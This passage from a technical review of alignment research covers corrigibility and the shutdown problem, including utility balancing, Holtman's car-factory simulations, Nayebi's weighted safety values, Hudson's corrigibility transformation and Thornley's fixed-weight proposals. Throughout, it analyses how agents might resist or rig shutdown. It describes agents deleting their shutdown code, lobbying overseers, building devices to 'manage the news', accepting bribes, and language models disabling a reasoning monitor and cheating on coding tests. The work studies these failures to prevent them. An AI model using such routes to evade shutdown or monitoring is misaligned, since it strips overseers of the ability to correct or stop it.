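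In the top row, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent spends five turns walking to the mother and back, because under its rule only a spoken answer changes its goal. This detour is certain to lose reward, since going straight north is better under both reward functions.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it gives the banker function a weight of one half, so it takes the money and counts this as a gain of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn). Judged by the answer the mother would have given, the money is worth nothing and the agent has lost 0.1.

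The third row matters most here because the process is unriggable and the agent still goes wrong. The father is closer, so the standard agent asks him and does as he says. It gets 9.7 or 0.7 when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree, for an average of 2.45 over the four cases. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and gets 5.0, only slightly more than the 4.9 it would get by taking the money without asking anyone. If the penalty per turn were 0.13 instead of 0.1, it would skip the trip too. An uninfluenceable goal removes the incentive to choose an informant for the answer they will give, but the agent may still decide that finding out isn't worth the extra turns.

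The figure of 2.45 also depends on whose answer counts as correct. If the designers had chosen walking west as the default, the father's answer would have been correct and the standard agent would have scored its full 5.2. The experiment shows that the counterfactual agent stays with the source its designers picked, but they still have to pick a good one.

### Do human values come first?

Optimists about value learning think most of this trouble is avoidable. They hold that what people want is a fact settled before the agent does anything, and that people's words and actions are evidence of it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called the assistance game, has this structure. A human knows the reward function, and an assistant that doesn't know it tries to maximise it by learning from what the human does. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* classes this as direct learning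 of the intended reward function, and counts it as uninfluenceable.

The optimists can argue that manipulation makes no sense for such an agent. Suppose it could force someone to say "death" when asked to choose between cake and death. If it understands that its own action produced the answer, the answer isn't evidence of what the person wants. If it doesn't understand this, it has no reason to force the answer. An agent that gains by forcing answers must have been built with a rule that counts even forced answers as evidence, and the optimists would say that nobody should write such a rule.

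This is right about the structure, but it moves the difficulty into the model of how people's behaviour reflects their values. The agent never observes the true reward, so it can't learn that model from its data, and the designer has to supply it. A common choice is to assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuing what they want. Suppose the designer goes further and assumes that people always report their happiness accurately. If someone with a gun to his head says he is perfectly happy, the agent concludes that he enjoys being threatened, and its model counts this as learning a fact about him without influencing anything.

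Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process "will almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is a problem for anyone who wants to be able to correct a system after turning it on. The paper leaves open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

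Recent theoretical work has mostly kept the assumption that the human's values are set before the interaction begins. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the human already acts well. The human is still learning how to get what she wants, but her reward function stays the same, and the system that infers it only watches. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. Under that condition, it gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee that, over many rounds, the human and the assistant do on average at least about 63% as well as the best pair of fixed strategies chosen in hindsight.

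They also prove that no comparable guarantee is possible if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In their example, the assistant must guess which of three things the human wants, and the human has only two signals. In hindsight, some fixed code would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the adversary can always pick a preference that the pair will convey with probability at most 1/2, so their expected success rate stays at least one sixth below that code's, however many rounds they play. This is a worst case, because real preferences that respond to an assistant aren't chosen to defeat it. But it shows that the proof depends on the sequence of preferences being fixed in advance.

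Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the assumption. They draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often form preferences while choosing. People favour a treatment described by its survival rate over the same treatment described by its death rate, and their preferences depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or price the options. On this view, asking a person what she wants changes what she wants, and there may be no earlier fact for an uninfluenceable process to learn. The objection is stronger for some values than for others. Whether someone wants tea this afternoon is plausibly settled before the agent asks, whereas what she would want for the world in a thousand years may depend on how she comes to think about it.

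Under the counterfactual construction, the agent serves the preferences that people would have had without it. This puts the goal outside the agent's reach, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds that an objective of this kind can still reward influence on people. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but does nothing about it. He would go on wanting it if left alone, so an assistant that serves this wish pushes him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, and by his new preferences every further day is worth −10.

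Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should limit how an AI system changes people's preferences, because preventing all such change is implausible. In their model, preferences are part of the state of the world and depend on the system's actions, so the model deliberately includes the causal path that an uninfluenceable process removes. They constrain the whole course of a person's preferences. One constraint requires that the person, looking back with the preferences she ends up with, does not reject what happened. A system could meet that requirement by shaping her final preferences to approve of what happened, so they also want to cap how far it may shift her preferences and beliefs. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and someone would still have to set the cap.

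## What does utility balancing achieve, and where does it fail?

Fixing an agent's goal before it starts prevents the agent from influencing the goal, but also makes mistakes in the goal harder to correct. Designers who expect to make mistakes will at least want to be able to turn the agent off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes the shutdown problem as building useful agents that don't resist being turned off. The problem is hard because staying on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Utility balancing compensates the agent for a shutdown, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button.

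### One button and two utility functions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes another action. The programmers have written a normal utility function N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine N and S into one utility function that meets five conditions, or desiderata:

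1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they treat the shutdown button as a small model of this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops one of their requirements, that the agent not cause the button to be pressed, because people might welcome an agent that encouraged them to shut it down when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

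The naive combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and a press has probability 0.5. The agent can tamper with the button to lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Tampering reduces N by 1 but doesn't change S, so the agent loses that 1 only if nobody presses the button.

| Utility of a shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
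|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 30 | 20 | 11.1 | 27.9 |

If a shutdown is worth 2, preventing a press gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, compared with 6 for leaving the button alone. If a shutdown is worth 30, causing a press gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9, compared with 20 for leaving the button alone. The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row.

Soares and colleagues prove two general theorems to this effect. If the utility of a shutdown is low enough, an agent that can make a button press less likely will give up some utility to do so. If it is high enough, an agent that can make a press more likely will give up some utility to do that. With the figures above, the agent gains by preventing a press when the utility of a shutdown is below 7.75, and by causing one when it is above 10.25. If tampering reduced utility by only 0.1, these limits would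 be 9.775 and 10.025, so the less utility the agent loses by tampering, the more exactly the programmers have to set the value. Setting it too high can be dangerous even if the agent can't reach its own button, because the agent might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

The programmers could try to set the value at exactly 10, but they would have to know in advance how well the agent will do. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects. An agent that wins the lottery, for example, has more to lose from a shutdown. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for tampering don't solve this either, since an agent with a reason to deceive people would look for methods the penalty doesn't cover.

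### Calculating the compensation

Armstrong's 2010 proposal adjusts the utility function by a calculated amount. It groups together all possible worlds that have the same history up to the event in question, such as an explosion that would destroy the agent. Within each group, E₁ contains the worlds in which the event happens and E₀ those in which it doesn't. The new utility of a world ω in E₁ is

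v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here u is the original utility function, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) are its averages over the two sets. All other worlds keep their original utility. Subtracting U(E₁) brings the average over E₁ to zero, and adding U(E₀) then makes it equal to the average over E₀.

Armstrong preferred the event to be something like a quantum measurement, partly because its probability would stay constant. With other events, he saw a risk that the agent would work out beforehand that the event was certain. It would then have to average over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. A button that people press can easily cause this problem.

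Soares and colleagues use a version of the method in their three-step model. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is N. If somebody does, it is S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and f is the balancing term:

f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

Suppose shutdown is worth 2, and normal operation is worth 10 if the agent leaves the button alone. The balancing term f is then 8, so the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If it tampers to make a press more or less likely, normal operation is worth only 9, so f is 7 and the agent expects 9 either way. Tampering therefore lowers its expected utility by 1, however much it changes the probability of a press.

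In general, the agent's expected utility equals E[N | no press; a], so it will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because f depends only on its first action and can't affect its choice of last action. But before the press, it behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, so it can gain by arranging for a press to follow bad luck. This problem is covered in the next section.

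Armstrong and O'Rourke give a version for an agent that switches from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives a single corrective, or compensatory, reward:

C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected under R if the switch had not happened, and V(R′) is what it now expects under R′. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. For example, the concert robot could be rewarded first for judging ages at the door and then for serving drinks. Giving out an extra wristband would earn it one more drink's worth of reward later, but C subtracts the same amount. So the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves everyone who wears one.

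### No reason to keep the button working

The balancing term also compensates the agent for damage it does to its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can make the machines stop when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra work. In the figures below, the extra work reduces utility by 0.1, and a shutdown that leaves the machines running has a utility of −1,000.

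| | Machines that stop | Machines that keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown utility | 2 | −1,000 |
| Balancing term | 7.9 | 1,010 |
| What the agent expects if somebody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent chooses machines that keep running. These machines make a shutdown disastrous, but the balancing term rises by the size of the loss plus the extra 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain in normal operation and however large the loss in a shutdown, so it has no reason to build successors that obey shutdown commands. They point out that this follows from making the agent act exactly like a maximiser of N before a press, so their fourth and fifth conditions are in tension.

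An article about Armstrong's method on the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with finding the same flaw in the original proposal. The agent has to recalculate the balancing term as its situation changes. If it ignores future recalculations when it plans, it will disagree with its future versions, which will use a different term. If it takes them into account, anything that makes it perform worse after the button is pressed also raises its future compensation, so it can delete its own shutdown code and expect to lose nothing.

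In 2010 Armstrong expected that an agent redesigning itself would keep the adjustment to its utility, but he warned that this was not automatic. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their corrective reward isn't stable, because an agent could delete it without losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full V(R′), which gives the agent a small stake in what happens after the switch.

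### A car factory that works out its own balance

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tried to repair the method. He simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can predict the future perfectly. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby the public. Electric cars always earn it 1 each. Petrol cars earn it 2 each until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 each after that. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6.

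An agent with no balancing term lobbies to delay the press. It delays the press until step 12 if each round of lobbying adds half a step, and until the end if each round adds a full step.

One remedy is to raise the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2, so that the agent earns as much after the press as before. In the simulation this stops the lobbying. With a reward of 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and with 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. The designers would have to set the reward correctly before they turned the agent on, because if people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the reward instead.

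Holtman therefore has the agent calculate the balancing term itself at the moment of the press:

f = V(N) − V(S)

V(N) is the value an agent with the normal reward function could expect from that moment on, and V(S) is the corresponding value for an agent with the shutdown reward function. With this term, the simulated agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that. It never lobbies, even when one round could move the press by five steps.

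The 2015 formula did worse in the same factory. It depends on what the agent would expect given that nobody presses the button, which is undefined once the agent is certain that somebody will. When Holtman's simulator used zero for the undefined value, the agent lobbied to delay the press. He then removed the "press" and "no press" conditions from the formula, but the new version still starts its calculation one step before the press. If the agent spends that step lobbying, it also builds nine petrol cars, worth 18 by the normal reward and −18 by the shutdown reward. The difference of 36 becomes an unintended bonus, and an agent with enough lobbying power brings the press forward to collect it sooner.

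Holtman also disputes that a balanced agent must lose its shutdown behaviour. Holtman's model makes the utility function part of the world, where the agent can rewrite it, whereas the 2015 model puts it outside the world, where nothing can change it. Suppose that V(N) is 10 and V(S) is 2 at the moment of the press. An agent that has kept its shutdown function gets 2 + 10 − 2 = 10. An agent that has replaced it with a worse function might get only 0 as measured by the original function, but V(S) is still calculated with the original function, so the balancing term is still 10 − 2 = 8 and the total is 8. The agent would therefore expect less from replacing its shutdown function, so it keeps it.

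Utility balancing protects the shutdown function but not the equipment that a shutdown requires. If the factory can no longer build electric cars, V(S) falls along with the agent's real performance, and the balancing term offsets the loss. In the simulation, the agent would not give up a single car to prevent a fault that would end electric production. It was also indifferent between a second production line that it could stop and one that it couldn't.

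Holtman corrects both problems with a penalty of 10,000 whenever V(S) falls below a set minimum. The penalty also applies in the imagined future without a press, so the timing of the press does not affect the penalty. The agent then prevents the fault and builds the line it can stop. A line that makes only petrol engines would not trigger the penalty, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on an agent's general interest in keeping control of what it builds. He also tried giving the agent only 90% of the balancing term. The agent built the line it could stop, but it also lobbied a little.

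### What the repaired agent still does

While trying to complete his proof, Holtman found a stranger problem, which he calls "virtual self-sabotage". The agent builds a device that reads its reward function and slows down electric car production if it finds only the shutdown function. The device never slows the real agent, which has the combined function. But V(S) is calculated for an imagined agent that has only the shutdown function, and the device does slow that agent, which lowers V(S). If V(S) falls from 2 to 0, the real agent gets 2 + 10 − 0 = 12 after a press instead of 10. In the simulation, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman's revised term gives the imagined agent the same stored function as the real one, so the device can't tell them apart.

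The repaired agent can still influence the button. It has no reason to sacrifice output to do so, but a small side benefit is enough to change its behavior. In simulation, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced output in one step by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised output by 1%. Holtman proposes making the button physically hard to tamper with. For instance, the agent could keep using its normal reward function only while it receives a steady stream of signed messages, so that people could "press the button" by no longer sending them.

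Outsiders can also bribe the agent to delete its balancing term. In one simulation, the agent refuses a visitor's offer of four extra petrol cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the bribe needed to just over 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that too large a penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely events such as meteorite strikes.

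The design also makes the agent plan badly. It knows when the press will come but ignores this when it invests. In one run, it stops production in step 6 to improve its petrol line, although the press at the end of that step means it will never use the improvement.

Holtman proves that his agent meets the five conditions, and a sixth about maintaining the equipment, provided that it can preserve its reward function in its world and that the designers make tampering disadvantageous enough. He adds that in later work he found a case where an agent meets all six and still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

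### Ranking safety above performance

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gives up on indifference and makes the agent value safety more than its task. In the basic model, an assistant can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or turn itself off. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms, from the most to the least important:

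- **Deference:** 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else.
- **Access to the switch:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution:** a penalty for changing the expected values of a list of other quantities, again compared with doing nothing.
- **The task:** ordinary usefulness, which must stay within fixed limits.

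The weights have to be far enough apart that less important terms can't outweigh more important ones. Suppose that the task utility is always between −10 and 10 and that any lapse in caution lowers the caution utility by at least 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 73 = 146 on deference and loses at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on truthfulness, caution and the task combined. It loses nothing on access to the switch, so the assistant waits regardless of the task utility.

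Unlike a balancing term, these weights don't have to match another quantity exactly, and they don't compensate the agent for making a shutdown worse. The drawback is that the agent waits for approval whenever it can, so someone has to review its actions.

The term for access to the switch still constrains an average. Suppose the assistant thinks the switch is equally likely to be connected or disconnected. If it reverses the wiring without looking, the probability that the switch works is still 1/2 and the penalty is zero, even though in either case the assistant has changed whether the switch works. The caution term might penalize this, depending on what is on its list.

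Nayebi extends the result to many steps and to assistants that create others, which inherit the five terms by definition. The proof also allows for errors in learning and planning, but it needs a very short-sighted assistant. Its safety margins, the amounts by which the safety terms outweigh what the assistant could gain by violating them, must all exceed

2Mγ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the present one, and M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task utility. The margin for caution is always less than the caution weight, which is the smallest of the four, so M is more than four times this margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which gives the assistant little reason to plan ahead.

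### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* sets the discount factor to zero but keeps long-term planning by building a forecast into the reward. The agent can refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. For each action, it predicts the long-term reward it would earn under its original goal if it took that action and refused. It receives this prediction as an immediate reward, plus a small bonus if it accepts the shutdown or change.

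With the earlier figures, a shutdown worth 2 and a bonus of 0.1, the options compare as follows.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept | 6 | 10.1 |
| Prevent a press and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Prevent a press and accept | 8.3 | 9.1 |

Since the agent loses nothing by refusing, it would waste effort by preventing a press, even under its original goal. The transformed goal makes accepting slightly better than refusing. The transformed reward doesn't include the utility of a shutdown, so the agent can't gain by spoiling it. The agent also receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, which removes the incentive to tamper with the reward afterwards.

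Hudson proves that, under certain assumptions, no goal that makes an agent accept updates serves its original goal better than the one utility balancing produces. But utility balancing doesn't discourage the agent from preventing a button press when it loses nothing by doing so, and the agent may still block a shutdown as an unintended side effect. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist updates, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

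In small simulated grids, agents trained on the transformed reward usually accepted a shutdown without seeking or avoiding it, which agents trained by other methods almost never did. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if they planned to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. Hudson gave the models this goal only in a prompt, and leaves training language models on the transformed reward to future work.

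## What happens when the agent disregards how likely shutdown is?

A balanced agent has to recalculate its compensation whenever its prospects change. A simpler design gives normal operation and shutdown fixed weights in the agent's calculations. For example, the agent might plan as if there is a 25% chance that somebody will press the button, whatever the real probability, so it gains nothing by changing the real probability. But it can still decide the circumstances in which somebody presses the button, and its score depends heavily on them.

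### An arm and an asteroid

The Arbital article on Armstrong's method calls this design "naive utility mixing". Before any press, the agent gives each action a the following score, where N and S are again the normal and shutdown utilities:

0.75 × E[N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[S | press; a]

Both expectations are conditional. The first averages N over only the histories in which nobody presses the button, and the second averages S over only the histories in which somebody does.

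The article tests the design on an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. Suppose N is 100 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it strikes, and a shutdown is worth 50 either way. If the agent does nothing, people press the button 10% of the time, whether or not the asteroid strikes. The asteroid strikes in 99% of the histories where no one presses the button, so N averages 1 in those histories and the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 50 = 13.25.

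| | Real chance of a press | Real chance of a strike | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 99% | 13.25 |
| Guard the button | 1% | 99% | 13.25 |
| Launch a deflector that usually works | 10% | 10% | 80 |
| Commit to a press exactly when the asteroid strikes | 99% | 99% | 87.5 |

Guarding the button doesn't change the score, which is what the designers wanted. In the last row, the agent builds an arm that presses the button if the asteroid strikes and blocks it otherwise. The asteroid now misses in every history without a press, so N averages 100 there and the score is 75 + 12.5 = 87.5. The arm doesn't affect whether the asteroid strikes, but it ensures that every strike happens in a history with a press, where it doesn't lower the score.

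The agent prefers the arm to a deflector that would prevent most strikes. Once it has the arm, a deflector adds nothing to its score, so it has no reason to build both. It would also accept any loss below 74.25 units of utility, whether or not the button is pressed, to have the arm. According to the article, the agent treats the button as an "outcome pump", an imaginary machine that makes unlikely events happen on demand. It plans as if its commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

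The balancing term from the previous section has the same flaw. A balanced agent's expected utility is E[N | no press; a], which amounts to giving weight 1 to the case where the button isn't pressed and weight 0 to the case where it is. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every history without a press, so the plan is worth 10. This is usually called "managing the news". A balanced agent could stake everything on a very unlikely outcome and arrange to be shut down if the gamble fails.

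### The lottery ticket

A reader raised an early version of this objection in the comments on Armstrong's post about utility indifference. The reader argued that an agent indifferent to dying should buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it loses. Suppose the ticket costs 1 unit and has a 1% chance of a net gain of 99, so its average net gain is 0. If the agent survives only when it wins, its expected utility given survival is 99. Indifference makes death worth as much as survival, so the plan seems to be worth 99. The agent would have to bind itself in advance, because after losing it would have no reason to go through with the plan.

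Armstrong replied that his 2010 formula doesn't work this way, because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the protected event, such as a quantum measurement that decides whether a detonator works. By the time anything sets off the detonator, the ticket has already lost, so the agent assigns −1 to both "lost and destroyed" and "lost and survived". The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, no better than buying no ticket. The reader tried a variant in which a helper plays the lottery and the agent avoids seeing the result, but eventually agreed with Armstrong. The history includes whatever has happened in the world, even if the agent hasn't seen it.

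The answer depends on the event being a chance process that the agent can't link to anything else, and Armstrong made an exception for agents that could manipulate quantum events. A button is much easier to link. If an arm presses it exactly when the asteroid strikes, then no world has a strike without a press, and the formula can't make the comparison it needs. Fixed weights and the 2015 balancing term avoid this problem by averaging over all histories without a press, including ones with a different past, but this averaging makes them vulnerable to the lottery trick.

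Designers could put a quantum device between the button and the off switch. The agent would then be indifferent to whether the device worked, but it would plan as if every attempt to shut it down would fail.

### Looking for a stable action

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press instead of an arbitrary 25%. According to the Arbital article on Armstrong's method, the simple version of their rule requires an action a₀ and a number q such that a₀ scores best when a press has the fixed weight q, and q is the true probability of a press if the agent takes a₀.

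With the numbers above, the arm passes this test, even though the rule was supposed to exclude it. The arm makes a press 99% likely, so it scores 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, compared with 50.4 for the deflector and 49.51 for doing nothing.

In other cases, no action passes. Suppose a shutdown is worth 50 if the asteroid misses and 0 if it strikes. The agent can do nothing, build the arm, or build a reversed arm that presses the button exactly when the asteroid misses.

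| Weight on a press | Score for doing nothing | Score for the arm | Score for the reversed arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, the true figure if the agent does nothing | 0.95 | 90 | 5 |
| 99%, the true figure with the arm | 0.505 | 1 | 49.5 |
| 1%, the true figure with the reversed arm | 0.995 | 99 | 0.5 |

If the agent chooses to do nothing, the arm looks best. If it chooses the arm, the reversed arm looks best, and if it chooses the reversed arm, the arm looks best again. Choosing between the two arms at random doesn't help, because it weakens the link between the press and the asteroid, so one of the two arms scores better than the random choice whatever the weight.

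Olah and Taylor's full proposal replaces the conditional expectations with interventions on the button, which a later section covers.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley also arrives at fixed weights, but starts from a proposal to train agents that have no preferences about how long they run. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before the shutdown. The central condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is that the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses each.

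An agent can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. A money-making agent might prefer a one-step run that earns $2 to a one-step run that earns $1, but have no preference between either of these and a two-step run that earns $5. If it valued both one-step runs the same as the two-step run, it would have to value them the same as each other. It prefers the $2 run, so its preferences must be incomplete.

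In practice, an agent's actions lead to lotteries over trajectories of different lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every trajectory length at least a small probability whatever it does, because an agent that updates by Bayes's rule can never raise a probability from zero. Every real choice, including whether to resist shutdown, is then between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and the agent can have preferences between such lotteries.

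Under the next condition, an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley's example is a customer who likes all the flavours in an ice cream shop equally and gets one by spinning a wheel. The customer has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Together with the lack of preferences between lengths, this condition implies a property called Neutrality. Under Neutrality, the agent chooses option X over option Y if X is at least as good for every length and better for some length, no matter how much the two options differ in how likely each length is.

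Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a short run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent allows the shutdown, because it makes one more paperclip that way however long the run lasts. Resisting almost always uses some resources, so Thornley concludes that neutral agents will almost never resist on purpose. They might still resist by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button because it was the most convenient site.

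### How Neutrality becomes a set of fixed weights

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better for short runs and another for long ones. An agent might be able to earn $1 now or, if it is still running at the next step, $3 then. To cover such cases, Thornley proves a stronger result called Neutrality+, which says that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the lengths. In symbols, it chooses the option with the highest value of

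the sum, over all lengths l, of u_l(X_l)

Here X_l is what the option offers given length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. Besides Neutrality, the proof uses four conditions:

- Among runs of any one length, the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.
- A gain at one length counts as equal to a gain at another if the agent doesn't mind which of them it gets in a lottery that gives each length probability 1/2.
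- Preferences are transitive.
- If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same length probabilities, it stays indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

Suppose option X is worth 0 in a short run and 5 in a long one, while option Y is worth 2 in either. X has the higher sum, but Neutrality alone doesn't determine which one the agent prefers. Suppose a third option is worth 0 in a short run and 4.5 in a long one, with both lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers X to this option. Moving 2.25 units from the third option's long run to its short one makes it worth 2.25 in either. By the second and fourth conditions, the agent is indifferent to this move, and the resulting option is better than Y at both lengths. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y. The general proof repeats this kind of move as many times as necessary.

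Suppose the agent can take $1 now or wait for $3 that it gets only in a long run. Adding the short-run and long-run payoffs, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Designers can also give some run lengths more weight. If an extra dollar in a short run counts as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as if short runs were half as likely as long ones.

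Thornley sees this flexibility as an advantage over utility balancing, which makes agents plan as if they will never be shut down. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can give early shutdown a realistic weight. It also doesn't need false beliefs, since it can know that it could change the probability of a shutdown. It still avoids damage, because only a shutdown signal ends a trajectory. A rubbish-collecting robot that is certain to receive the signal at step 5 would still wait for a gap in the traffic to avoid being run over.

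### The asteroid again

If a press means a short run and no press means a long one, the score under Neutrality+ has the same form as the fixed-weight formula. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and the same utilities, the agent with the arm again scores 87.5, compared with 13.25 for doing nothing. Thornley concedes that agents of this kind have an incentive to manage the news, and gives a case where this leads to resisting shutdown. A money-making agent is about to see a coin toss. A bad toss means a long run with total earnings of $2. A good toss probably leads to an early shutdown with the same total, but the agent earns $5 if it keeps running. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the toss is good.

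| | No robot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad toss, long run, $2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good toss, early shutdown, $2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good toss, long run, $5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average earnings in short runs | $2 | $2 |
| Average earnings in long runs | $2.50 | $3.33 |

The agent builds the robot because the robot adds more good long runs, which raises the average for long runs. The agent ignores that the robot also makes long runs more likely.

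Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, partly because the agent has to commit to resisting shutdown before it learns the result of the toss. If it waits until after a good toss, resisting costs it money at every trajectory length, so it allows the shutdown.

Building the robot would usually cost something too. If it costs $1, the averages fall to $1 for short runs and $2.33 for long ones, and an agent that weighs the two equally doesn't build it. But a cost deters the agent only when it is large compared with what the agent stands to gain. The same agent would build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents, and in the asteroid example the arm would have to take at least 74.25 units to build to deter the agent.

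The agent ignores the probability of shutdown, so it would also choose the easiest way of committing itself, even if people were almost certain to notice and shut it down immediately. Thornley therefore expects most such attempts to be obvious, though people would still have to be watching for them. *ShutdownMod*, a 2026 method that Thornley helped to develop, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run and checks whether the agent stops. This tests the agent's own response, so it could miss an arrangement the agent had made earlier for something else to resist shutdown.

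Thornley's remaining argument is that a hidden commitment that takes little effort would probably be fairly harmless. The agent would do best by committing to shut itself down immediately unless it gets the very best news, and it would then gain little from also planning to resist shutdown. This makes resistance less worrying, but such an agent would not be much use. In the asteroid example, it shuts itself down 99 times out of 100 and leaves the asteroid alone.

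Managing the news also gives the agent preferences that conflict with its later ones. In another of Thornley's examples, resisting shutdown reduces what the agent earns in long runs from $6 to $5, so the agent doesn't resist. Suppose a coin toss first decides whether it will face this choice or get a long run worth $1. Before the toss, its average earnings in long runs are $2.78 if it will resist and $1.83 if it won't, so it wants its later self to resist. This reversal violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite its own preferences. Thornley replies that rewriting them would be difficult, would use up resources and would be easy to notice.

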